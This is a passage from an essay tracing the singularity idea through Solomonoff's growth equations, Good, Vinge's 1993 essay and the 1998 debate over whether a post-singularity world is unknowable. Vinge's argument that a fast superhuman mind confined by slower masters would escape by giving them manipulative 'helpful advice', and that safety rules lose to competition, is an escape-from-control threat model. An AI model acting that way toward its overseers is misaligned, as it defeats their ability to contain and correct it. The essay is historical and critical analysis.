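| A | Dartmouth summer study group, the start of modern AI research | 1956 |
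| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | Problem solving near human level in chosen fields, such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
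| F | Capacity near that of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | Capacity many times that of the community | About 11 years after F |

Solomonoff thought the general theory was the main bottleneck and complained that commercial work was drawing bright graduate students away from it. If the theory took as long as he thought more likely, the steps would add up to a date for milestone G between the mid-2010s and the mid-2040s. The evidence on self-improvement in 1985 was discouraging. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. These failures showed that weak programs could not start the process, but did not show what a machine of human ability could do.

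The simplest version of the runaway is a series of shrinking intervals. Solomonoff reckoned that the cost of a given amount of computing halved about every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, twice as many minds would be at work, and the cost would halve every two years. Now suppose that each doubling of computing power doubles the speed of the next round of research. The doubling times then shrink as they do on a hyperbolic curve, and if the first is T years, the total is

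S = T + T/2 + T/4 + T/8 + …

If the first term is T and each later term is half the one before, the terms after the first add up to half the total, S. So S = T + S/2, which gives S = 2T. Chalmers quotes a version published in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the risks of AI. In that version, the first doubling takes two years, so the limit comes after four years. After ten doublings, computing would be 1,024 times as fast, and the limit would be less than a day and a half away.

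This works only if every part of the cycle speeds up. If a factory needed three months to make each new generation of chips, however fast their designers thought, the doublings could never come more often than four times a year, and growth would settle into an exponential curve. More generally, Ord argues that growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, falls rapidly toward zero. Chalmers adds that physics rules out an endless series in any case, but that the limits of physics probably lie far above the human brain. He also distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If machines designed successors 10 percent more intelligent every two years, without getting faster, the machines built after twenty years would be about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first.

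Solomonoff's equations count minds instead of the speed of a single mind. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Then

c' = R·x and (ln x)' = A·c.

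In words, the community grows by as much as the money will buy, and computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. The constant A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Together the equations give

c' = A·(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The squared term makes the growth hyperbolic once c is large. If nothing is spent on machines, c stays at 1 and computing keeps getting cheaper at the old exponential rate. Any steady spending makes c reach infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He put it at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (An exact solution gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4.) Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. Sandberg likewise concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical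 growth in such models generally.

To estimate when the infinity point would come, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match his generous estimate of the number of creative scientists and engineers in the field, would cost 100 billion dollars. Repeated halving over forty years would reduce this to about 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity point about eleven years later, around 2036.

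Solomonoff did not believe the infinity would occur, because in science, he wrote, an infinity usually means that the equations fail as one approaches it. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Engineers had kept costs falling only by moving to radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technology coming for "several more orders of magnitude", but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". Still, he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years, which would be enough for milestone G.

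That fallback is less cautious than it sounds, because it depends on trusting Solomonoff's equations almost up to the infinity he discarded. With R = 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundred times its starting size only about six weeks before the infinity point. By then a dollar must buy some 8,700 times as much computing as in 2025, an improvement that would have taken 52 years at the old pace. Including the thousandfold gain assumed before 2025, the total improvement is almost seven orders of magnitude.

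In an afterthought, he acknowledged that brain-scale hardware might cost three to ten times more than he had said. If the cost halved every four years, that would delay the start by six to thirteen years. He thought another error might cancel out this one. The parts of one large machine can share all their information, whereas human scientists have to talk to one another, so a machine with n times the capacity might be far more than n times as productive.

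### What the machines would bring

Solomonoff expected a scientific community enlarged a hundredfold to do a century's work in a year. He asked readers to imagine relativity, automobiles, airplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving within twelve months. He forecast how much would change without guessing what the inventions would be.

Solomonoff was still hopeful about foresight. He thought intelligent machines could explain each new technology, and that people would be foolish to use any that the machines could not make intelligible. The machines would also predict the results of social action better than anyone had, because they would have better models and more computing power. But people might still ask biased questions, quantum mechanics limits any forecast, and a published prediction can change the behavior it describes, as when a traffic warning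 sends drivers down another road. In such cases, he noted, there may be no correct public prediction. Because no such machine existed in 1985, anyone writing then had to make forecasts without this help.

Good was bolder about details. In 1959 he expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, so that nobody would need to work. He thought this would lead to Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that it was essential to give them the aim of serving people. In 1962 he predicted overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because they would design efficient robots. He wanted a single machine under the United Nations, and supposed that rival American and Russian machines would decide to merge. In 1965 he wrote that the machines would transform society in "an unimaginable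 way", though he also imagined people fearing, respecting and perhaps loving them.

Good's forecasts about design stop at the first ultraintelligent machine, which he believed would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was nonetheless sure that their designs would be better. Vinge later complained that Good had not followed his own argument to its most disturbing consequences.

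Good and Solomonoff rate a machine by how well it does research and designs other machines, which leaves open what it would do with its other abilities. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that Good's machine might save humanity or make it redundant. He thought a "merely intelligent man" was unlikely to be able to predict its impact, though the temptation to speculate seemed irresistible.

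## Vernor Vinge joins the two claims, 1982 to 1995

Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, made Lukasiewicz's passing doubt about prediction half of his thesis. In 1982 he joined a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan. In a much later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled telling the audience that a machine of human intelligence would shake the world, and that what followed a superhuman one would be fundamentally unintelligible. He believed other people already had both ideas and he had added only a name, the technological singularity.

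In 2001 Vinge told the magazine *Locus* why the two ideas belonged together, in a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Once machines could match people, he said, "the creative impetus would not be from us", so what came next would be in some sense unknowable. Earlier inventions also had consequences that nobody expected, but people could understand them once they saw them. Vinge said that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, Twain would understand how things worked in a day or two and probably enjoy himself, but that nobody could explain the same century to a goldfish.

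The example is about explanation more than prediction. Twain could not have foreseen most of what he would find, but somebody could teach him the concepts he lacked. Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence would leave people like the goldfish, unable to be taught such concepts. Even the goldfish comparison falls short of the strong form of the unknowability claim, since a goldfish can learn to expect food when a shadow falls on the water.

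In January 1983 Vinge published a column of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. He lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond their understanding. In his 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he gave his reasons for expecting this soon.

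### Four routes and one curve

Vinge described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Researchers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that one could fairly call the users superhumanly intelligent.
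- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence, which is sound only if the routes can fail separately. Suppose each of the four has a 30 percent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. Now suppose that all four need computer hardware to keep improving, and that the chance of this is 60 percent. For each route's overall chance to stay at 30 percent, its chance must be 50 percent if the hardware does improve. The chance of at least one success then falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 56 percent. Vinge said that the first three routes depended largely on hardware. In his 2003 notes for a reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route did too, indirectly.

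He therefore based his date largely on the progress of hardware, which had followed an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely, so Vinge gave specific dates, 2005 to 2030, a range that ends four years from now. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, Kevin Kelly offered him an imaginary round trip through time. Vinge chose to go fifty years ahead, because by then either the singularity would have happened or people would probably know in detail why it couldn't. By that reasoning, the question would probably be settled by about 2045, some fifteen years after his forecast range ends.

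Getting a date from the curve requires knowing how much computing a human brain does. Vinge reported that experts disagreed widely about this at an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

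On a steady curve, these differences matter less than they seem to. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gain takes fifteen years and a ten-billionfold gain takes fifty. Even the most pessimistic figure would have put hardware level with the brain in the early 2040s. Vinge nevertheless concluded that if neurons were that powerful, the singularity might never happen, because he did not expect the curve to stay steady unless hardware design was automated. Engineers needed better and better automation to design increasingly complicated hardware. Without it, progress would level off in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful machines but none that would ever wake up. He thought most people would probably regard this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress, much as Gunther Stent had predicted in a 1969 book.

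This hedge weakens the forecast more than Vinge acknowledged. He used the hardware curve to date the arrival of machine intelligence, but he also thought the curve would flatten unless machines took over more of the design. Its past steadiness was therefore poor evidence for the later part of the curve, on which his date depended.

Vinge allowed for the same leveling off if Roger Penrose or John Searle turned out to be right. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued that human thought does things that no computation can do. Searle, a philosopher, argued that a computer can follow rules for handling symbols without understanding anything. Searle's argument is a much weaker objection to the singularity than Penrose's, since a machine that understood nothing might still design excellent chips. Neither man gave a reason why biologists could not improve a brain that already thinks.

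In the notes of 2003, Vinge wrote that he had left out the strongest objection. People might build all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organize it into a superhuman mind, because large software projects would defeat them. Half in jest, he proposed a law for such a world. The greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

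E = a·log H.

If hardware improves exponentially, so that H = e^(kt), then E = a·k·t, a straight line. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would add the same amount to what software could do. Under this law, faster hardware could not drive a runaway, but machines could still become superhuman, because a rising straight line eventually crosses any fixed level. In 2003, Vinge still thought his range of dates was reasonable.

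Vinge expected intelligence amplification, his term for improving people's minds with networks and interfaces, to be much easier than artificial intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He did not conclude that the singularity had arrived, so by "superhuman" he must have meant something that such tests do not measure.

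### Competition

Vinge argued that nobody would prevent the singularity. Even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, he wrote, work would continue. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Von Neumann had made a similar point about military advantage. Vinge added commercial and artistic rivals, which meant there would be many more rivals to police.

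But taking the final step first is an advantage only to someone who controls the result, and Vinge denied that anyone would control it. He wrote that Good's machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Governments that believed this would see that whoever took the final step would lose along with everyone else, so they would have a common interest in stopping short of it.

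Another passage in the essay suggests a reply, although Vinge did not offer it as one. He thought the event that set off the runaway would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that they had only been adjusting some parameters. If nobody can tell which step will set off the runaway, each one looks like ordinary, profitable automation, and nobody has a reason to give it up. The competition argument is therefore strongest when the danger is hard to foresee, and a clear warning that a particular step would be fatal would weaken it.

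Vinge also used competition to argue against attempts to make the machines safe. Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology, had proposed keeping superhuman machines under rules or in confinement and examining their results before using them. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favor the dangerous ones. He argued against confinement by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's planning would take about five minutes of the masters' time. After some years, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" to give them that would also set her free.

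### Faster minds and better minds

The prisoner in this example is an ordinary human mind that runs very fast, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, though he admitted it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought it would not unless someone also rewired it.

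A weakly superhuman machine could escape from confinement and do centuries of research in a week, but a patient person could follow its results, as a student today can follow three centuries of physics. The machine would leave people far behind without putting them in the position of the goldfish. In Vinge's argument, only strong superhumanity would do that, and he complained that most speculation about superintelligence dealt only with the weak kind.

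Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind is good evidence that speed alone is not enough to turn one kind of mind into another, but it doesn't show that there is a kind of mind above ours. Vinge based that claim on an analogy with the rise of humans among the animals. That rise is a single case, and none of the animals left behind had language.

His evidence for the date also points to weak superhumanity. The hardware curve measures how fast and how large computers are, and a faster computer runs the same mind faster. Strong superhumanity takes a further step, in which fast minds work out how to build better ones. That is quite plausible, because minds working a million times faster than ours could put a million years of effort into the problem in one year. But the hardware curve doesn't show how hard the problem is.

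### The writers' wall

Vinge met the problem as a writer long before he named it. In his early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), experimenters link a chimpanzee to a computer and raise it to human intelligence. The obvious sequel was a story about the first human to receive the same treatment. *Vinge's Law* quotes his later account of trying something similar, which the editor John Campbell rejected with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise, or senile.

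By 1993 Vinge thought the whole profession had run into the same trouble. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to say specifically what technology might do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the incomprehensible millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future. Even an empire spanning one solar system now seemed to belong to a time after humans.

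The writers' difficulty is weaker evidence that the future is unknowable than it looks, because a novelist needs characters, motives and scenes that readers can follow, and a forecaster does not. Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke (2003) that the difficulty arose partly because neither he nor his audience was post-human. Campbell's objection also applies well below the superhuman level. A novelist who is not a mathematician cannot write out a great mathematician's new proof, though he can say that she found one. Writers commonly spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, as the science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed. This makes the character seem to think faster than the author, which is weak superhumanity, but it helps little in portraying a mind that is better in kind.

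It is also unclear how many writers found the wall for themselves. Vinge told Blaschke that people who thought about technical progress ran into the problem mostly independently. The novelist Jo Walton, in *The Singularity Problem and Non-Problem* (2008), blamed Vinge's idea for the difficulty. She complained that most new science fiction either tried to portray people who were by definition incomprehensible or had to explain why no singularity had occurred, and that many authors seemed afraid to write about ordinary people with spaceships. To the extent that she is right, writers felt the wall because they had heard of it. But her complaint concerns a later period and does not explain Vinge's experience with Campbell.

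Vinge himself got around the wall in several ways, the simplest of which was a catastrophe. He wrote in *Omni* that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge did not have to describe the singularity, because none of his characters saw it. A few people from the twenty-first century come out of suspended animation after fifty million years and find the Earth empty. The *Introduction* to *Singularities* (2013), a scholarly book on science fiction, says they consider and reject alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war as explanations. One character instead argues from the growth curves that by 2200 people could increase human intelligence, and that some decades later they could probably achieve any goal they could state without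 contradiction. Fifty years after that they would still have goals, but not ones that "we could understand". Walton, who read the book in 1987, was astonished to find an afterword in which Vinge claimed to believe in the singularity. His 1993 essay dated it some 170 years earlier than the novel had.

Vinge invented the Zones of Thought for *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), an assumption he cheerfully called magical. What a mind or a machine can do depends on where in the galaxy it is. One zone allows superhuman intelligence. Another allows faster-than-light travel but not superhuman intelligence, a third allows neither, and in the Unthinking Depths, toward the center, even human intelligence is impossible. *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place in a zone where computers cannot improve beyond a certain level and nobody can solve very large software problems. In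 Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, Vinge said most people believed they lived in this kind of universe.

### One premise for both claims

The Zones suggest that Vinge thought minds better than ours would make the future unintelligible. He could keep starships and civilizations thousands of years old, and had to remove only those minds. In his essay, he likewise called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

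Both halves of his thesis rest on the premise that the new minds will be better than ours, so the combination is much less odd than it first appears. People will build such minds because they are worth having, and the minds will then improve on themselves, as Good had argued. But if they are better than ours, we cannot work out in advance what they will think of, so we cannot predict what will follow.

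The two claims require different degrees of superhuman intelligence, though. The arrival claim requires only a machine somewhat more intelligent than any person. Such a machine would be like an exceptionally gifted colleague, surprising but not beyond comprehension. In the *Wired* interview, Vinge moved quickly from the first claim to the second. If people ever made machines as smart as themselves, he told Kelly, it was "only a small leap" to machines smarter than any human, and things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". A small leap would not make everything unknowable, so Vinge needed the intelligence explosion to turn slightly superhuman machines into strongly superhuman ones quickly. Anyone who doubts the explosion therefore has grounds to doubt that the aftermath would be unknowable, even if superhuman machines arrive when Vinge predicted.

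"Completely" was also his most extreme wording. In 1998 Vinge wrote only that such progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances.

A friend of Vinge's who worked in robotics accepted the whole argument except the claim that the future would be unintelligible. He told Vinge that people whose own intelligence kept pace with the change would be able to understand that future, and that he intended to be one of them. Vinge agreed in the case of intelligence amplification. The later world would then be unintelligible only to people whose intelligence had not been amplified.

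His 1995 remarks to Kelly make this less reassuring. He said that a person who grew a million times greater would resemble her earlier self about as much as she resembles the fertilized egg she came from. He compared the original person to a thimbleful of indigo dye, which would color the water in a bathtub and leave a trace of blue in a swimming pool, but would disappear in the Atlantic Ocean. Somebody might then understand the world after the singularity, but probably not the person who had wanted to understand it.

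### What he predicted all the same

Vinge wrote that he could offer only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or a day after the event. He still makes many predictions about that period in the essay.

Vinge was most confident about the speed of progress. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection lets them, because they have to try things out in the world and survive or die as a result. People can run the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would speed up progress again by a similar amount. He expected the next century to bring developments that people had thought were a million years away, if they would happen at all. This argument concerns only the rate of progress, so he could make it without knowing what the machines would invent.

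Vinge listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility and thought it might not be the most frightening one. Thinking about how people treat animals led him to another possibility, in which the world after the singularity would still have uses for minds of about human ability, as parts of devices or of larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded devotion to their task that would put a person of our time in a mental hospital. These creatures might be the nearest thing to humans left. Vinge did not estimate how likely this outcome was.

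He was more definite about the strongly superhuman minds. He thought they would probably communicate at widely varying rates, some far beyond speech or writing. Parts of a self could be copied or merged, and a mind could grow or shrink to suit its problem. He called these "essential features" of the singularity. Because of them, he thought that ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, since those ideas presuppose separate, unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them. Part of the unknowability claim therefore depends on a fairly detailed forecast. If Vinge had not expected minds to merge, he would have had less reason to say that our moral concepts would fail. He also suggested what might replace them, such as rules for telling oneself from others by how much information passes between them.

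Kelly asked Vinge whether he saw any evidence that a singularity was coming. Vinge answered with Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen a sign of other intelligent life if it is common in the universe. One explanation was that civilizations destroy themselves. Another was that they become too strange for anyone to interact with, which he found increasingly persuasive because he could already see humanity becoming strange.

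This is weak evidence for the singularity, because the silence could equally well mean that civilizations destroy themselves or that no others exist. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that superhuman minds are unknowable. It requires nearly all of them to behave in ways we would not notice, since a single conspicuous civilization would undermine it. If we had no idea what such minds would do, we would have no more reason to expect silence than to expect many signals.

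### The avalanche

After arguing that the singularity was inevitable, Vinge qualified the claim by writing that "we are the initiators." He compared the singularity to an avalanche, since small things set off even the largest one. People are free to choose the initial conditions, he wrote, so that events unfold in ways "less inimical than others", but it might not be clear which nudge is the right one.

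The claim of inevitability covers only whether the event happens, and people can still influence what kind of event it is. That influence is useful only if they can foresee some of its effects. Choosing a starting point because it is less likely to end in extinction requires at least a very rough forecast of the aftermath. If Vinge had held the strong form of the unknowability claim, he would have had no reason to prefer one starting point to another.

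In Vinge's 2003 notes, the value of planning depends on the speed of the transition. In what he called a hard takeoff, the transition to superhuman control would take a few hundred hours. In a soft takeoff it would take decades, or perhaps more than a century, and people could experiment and correct their mistakes. He thought a hard takeoff would be very difficult to plan for, and that the worst kind would result from an arms race between two nations, which might surrender all human judgment in the last few hours. The competition argument here weakens the hope of choosing well, because rivals afraid of losing will not accept any precaution that slows them down.

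When Vinge began the essay, he had hoped that intelligence amplification would be a clearly safer way to begin the change, since people would take part in it themselves. By the end he was sure only that it might give them more options. One early reader had pointed out that amplifying a few individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge also worried that humans had evolved a deadly competitiveness over millions of years, and thought that a creature built from scratch might be much kinder.

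## The 1998 dispute over whether the aftermath is unknowable

Vinge called the world after the singularity unknowable and then described parts of it, and by 1998 several of his readers wanted him to drop the word. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, gave them a forum by organizing a debate. He limited it to Vinge's version of the singularity because he thought that conversations about the subject ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea closely. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did, including himself. I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec and Gunther Stent were among those who did not comment.

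The announcement, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998), limited each comment to 1,500 words. Vinge answered all thirteen comments. From September 6 to 19, anyone could join the argument on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments.

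Vinge remarked that people had usually challenged him on whether anyone could build a machine with a human-level mind. This group objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Some also disputed how fast change would come, which is a separate question from whether its results can be known.

### Probabilities for the unknown

The argument had started on the list that July. Dan Clemmensen, a subscriber, wrote that it was impossible to assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might choose to do, unless the laws of physics ruled it out. Hanson answered that Clemmensen probably couldn't calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though other people could. Clemmensen replied that he could look up that calculation or ask an expert, and then check the result himself, but that there was no literature or expert to consult on the motives of superintelligences.

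Hanson (1998) replied on July 20 that very little of what people know consists of equations derived from first principles, so a lack of equations doesn't amount to ignorance. Even if people knew nothing about the subject today, he argued, they might still be able to learn something by trying. He added that knowledge doesn't come labeled with the years to which it applies, and that the best banking experts already know things that bear on banking after the singularity. He also denied that people's knowledge of the future suddenly dropped to nothing at some point. People in 1998 knew more about 2098 than anyone had in 1898, he wrote, and they would probably know still more in ten years.

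The banking example assumes that the later world will have something like banks, which is part of what Clemmensen thought nobody could know. The argument about 2098 works if what we know about a year depends only on how far off it is. In that case, if we gradually learn more about a year as it approaches, we must know gradually less about years that are further away. But someone who believes in a singularity thinks our knowledge also depends on whether a superhuman mind will appear before the year in question. She can accept that forecasts of 2098 have improved since 1898 and still expect our knowledge to drop sharply for years after such a mind appears.

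Another subscriber thought the two sides were talking about different failures, failing to predict the future and failing to imagine it. People in 1798 could not have predicted how 1898 would turn out, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of preserving the dead for later revival. On this reading, Vinge worried that people would be unable to imagine the possibilities at all.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, argued in his comment that an event is predictable, in the ordinary sense, if we give some outcomes a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions of this kind about a world dominated by machines, though he expected them to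 be much less reliable than predictions are now.

The strong form of the unknowability claim cannot be expressed in probabilities. If no statement about the later world is better supported than its denial, every statement has a probability of 50 percent. Three mutually exclusive outcomes, such as humanity dying out, surviving under the control of machines, or surviving free of them, would then have a total probability of 150 percent, which is impossible. Anyone who holds the strong form must therefore refuse to give probabilities at all, as Clemmensen did for everything that physics allows.

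Nielsen preferred to start by excluding outcomes. Einstein's special theory of relativity, for example, implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which gives us good reason to think that no machine will do either. In 1982 two groups showed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Theories we already have may imply more limits that no one has noticed yet, and people can find them without knowing which future machines they will limit.

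He found similar limits in computer science. In one problem, Succinct Circuit Value, a computer must work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. This is possible in principle, but even fairly small cases would need more time and space than any real machine could have.

Vinge recalled suggesting, perhaps through one of his characters, that after the singularity people might attain any goal they could state and objectively measure. He now agreed that Nielsen had named some clear goals that nobody could attain.

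Nielsen acknowledged that this settles little. A person can know that no machine will copy an unknown quantum state without knowing whether any people will exist. Asking himself how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions, he answered, "I'm not sure", because forecasters do badly at this even within their own society. The physical limits he identified refute the strong form of the claim that the aftermath is unknowable, but they do little to weaken the intermediate form, which concerns questions that physics leaves open.

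### Steering without foresight

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" for three different things, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality is extremely rapid technological progress, and Superintelligence is the creation of minds greater than human. Unpredictability is the claim that people do not know much about the world afterward and that they cannot know much about it. Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three but had not made clear whether all three belonged to the definition. If progress became extremely rapid and superintelligence arrived, but the results proved predictable, one could say either that no singularity had happened or that Vinge had been wrong about what it was like. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, worth settling only so that people would not misunderstand one another.

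He doubted Unpredictability, and regretted that some people had made it a defining feature of the singularity, because it created "a mental block". He argued that if nobody could anticipate how present actions would affect the later world, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity turn out well. This objection applied to Vinge, who had urged people to choose the starting conditions carefully. But it shows only that believing in Unpredictability is harmful. We might still be unable to influence the outcome, however unwelcome that would be.

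Eugene Leitl, who had sided with Clemmensen in July, instead saw danger in trusting forecasts across decades of dramatic growth. In his answer to Hanson, Leitl (1998) wrote that such trust would give people the illusion that they could sensibly engineer their future strategies. He wanted models that would let people adjust their course as they fell into the singularity, without trying to see too far ahead too soon.

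Leitl's proposal is a reasonable answer to Bostrom if the change is slow, because people can then rely on short-range forecasts and adjust as they go. In a hard takeoff lasting a few hundred hours, people would have to make nearly all the important choices beforehand, and would need the long-range forecasts that Leitl distrusted. Vinge told Hanson that he liked to speculate about superhumans even though he thought they were unknowable, and that in a soft takeoff doing so would be "a matter of life and death".

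The Australian writer Damien Broderick brought Anders Sandberg's complaint about the idea into the exchange by quoting him. At the time, Sandberg distinguished three meanings of "singularity", though he would later count nine. In the Transcension, people change themselves into something completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is a date after which we can't predict or understand much of what happens.

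Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of these ideas. He argued that too many discussions of it ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity. In his view, this remark stopped all further inquiry, as "It is the Will of God" does among religious believers, and made people feel helpless. Hanson repeated the comparison in his comment. He wrote that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyze the world after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

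The July posts suggest that Hanson wasn't exaggerating much. But a claim that ends an inquiry may still be true. Physicists have rightly stopped looking for a perpetual motion machine because well-tested laws rule one out. Nobody in the 1998 exchange offered a comparable reason to stop trying to understand superhuman minds.

### Predictions from motives

Bostrom offered examples of what people could predict. He was reasonably confident that a superintelligence would start to colonize space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He noted that this conflicted with Vinge's suggestion that we see no alien civilizations because they become too strange to interact with. Vinge was by then less attached to that idea. In his reply to the novelist David Brin, he wrote that a tendency of intelligence to destroy itself would explain the apparent absence of aliens better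 than the singularity does.

Bostrom also expected that if many independent agents competed after the singularity, economic rationality would make some of their behavior predictable. Competitors that waste resources are at a disadvantage, whatever their goals. But he suspected that there might not be many independent agents.

Both predictions depend on assumptions about what superintelligences would be like. Clemmensen (1998) had already made this objection to a mathematical paper that Hanson sent him in July. He found the paper well reasoned but said it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about the structure and motivations of a superintelligence.

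Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose comment was the most enthusiastic of the thirteen, took this objection much further. He argued that we fill gaps in our picture of the future with default assumptions drawn from evolution, physics on the everyday scale, or game theory as mortals play it. He thought none of these assumptions would survive the singularity. To apply game theory to superhuman agents, we would first have to know whether they had conflicting goals, whether their resources were limited, and whether there was more than one of them. He proposed as a test that anyone who argues about life after the singularity must be able to program the argument into a blank-slate AI. He answered the question of what that life would be like with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

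The test is useful because forecasters must write down premises they would otherwise overlook. Some premises pass it better than Yudkowsky expected. For example, if nothing travels faster than light, any agent can reach only a limited amount of matter by a given date, so its resources stay limited however clever it is. Yudkowsky also made forecasts. He wrote of the Earth and Sun being reshaped into computing elements, and thought superintelligences would be better able than people to work out the ultimate good and more likely to be influenced by it. He told the list that his concept of the singularity included unknowability, yet in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) he offered "a series of educated guesses" about what life would be like afterward.

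Bostrom argued that people would choose a superintelligence's motives. Human beings will create the first superintelligence, or perhaps become it, so they should be able to influence its values. He saw no reason to fear that it would revolt and adopt a worthier goal once it was intelligent enough, since that tendency is at most a law of human psychology. With its advanced technology, it could then make the world conform to whatever it valued. Predicting the outcome might only require working out what its builders will value.

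He developed this into what he called the track hypothesis, which holds that the most influential people at the time will hold one of a fairly small number of plausible values. Each value defines an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of the thing valued. Once events are on the track to one of these states, they will continue until they reach it. Matter throughout the region that the superintelligence has colonized will gradually take on whatever structure best serves the chosen value.

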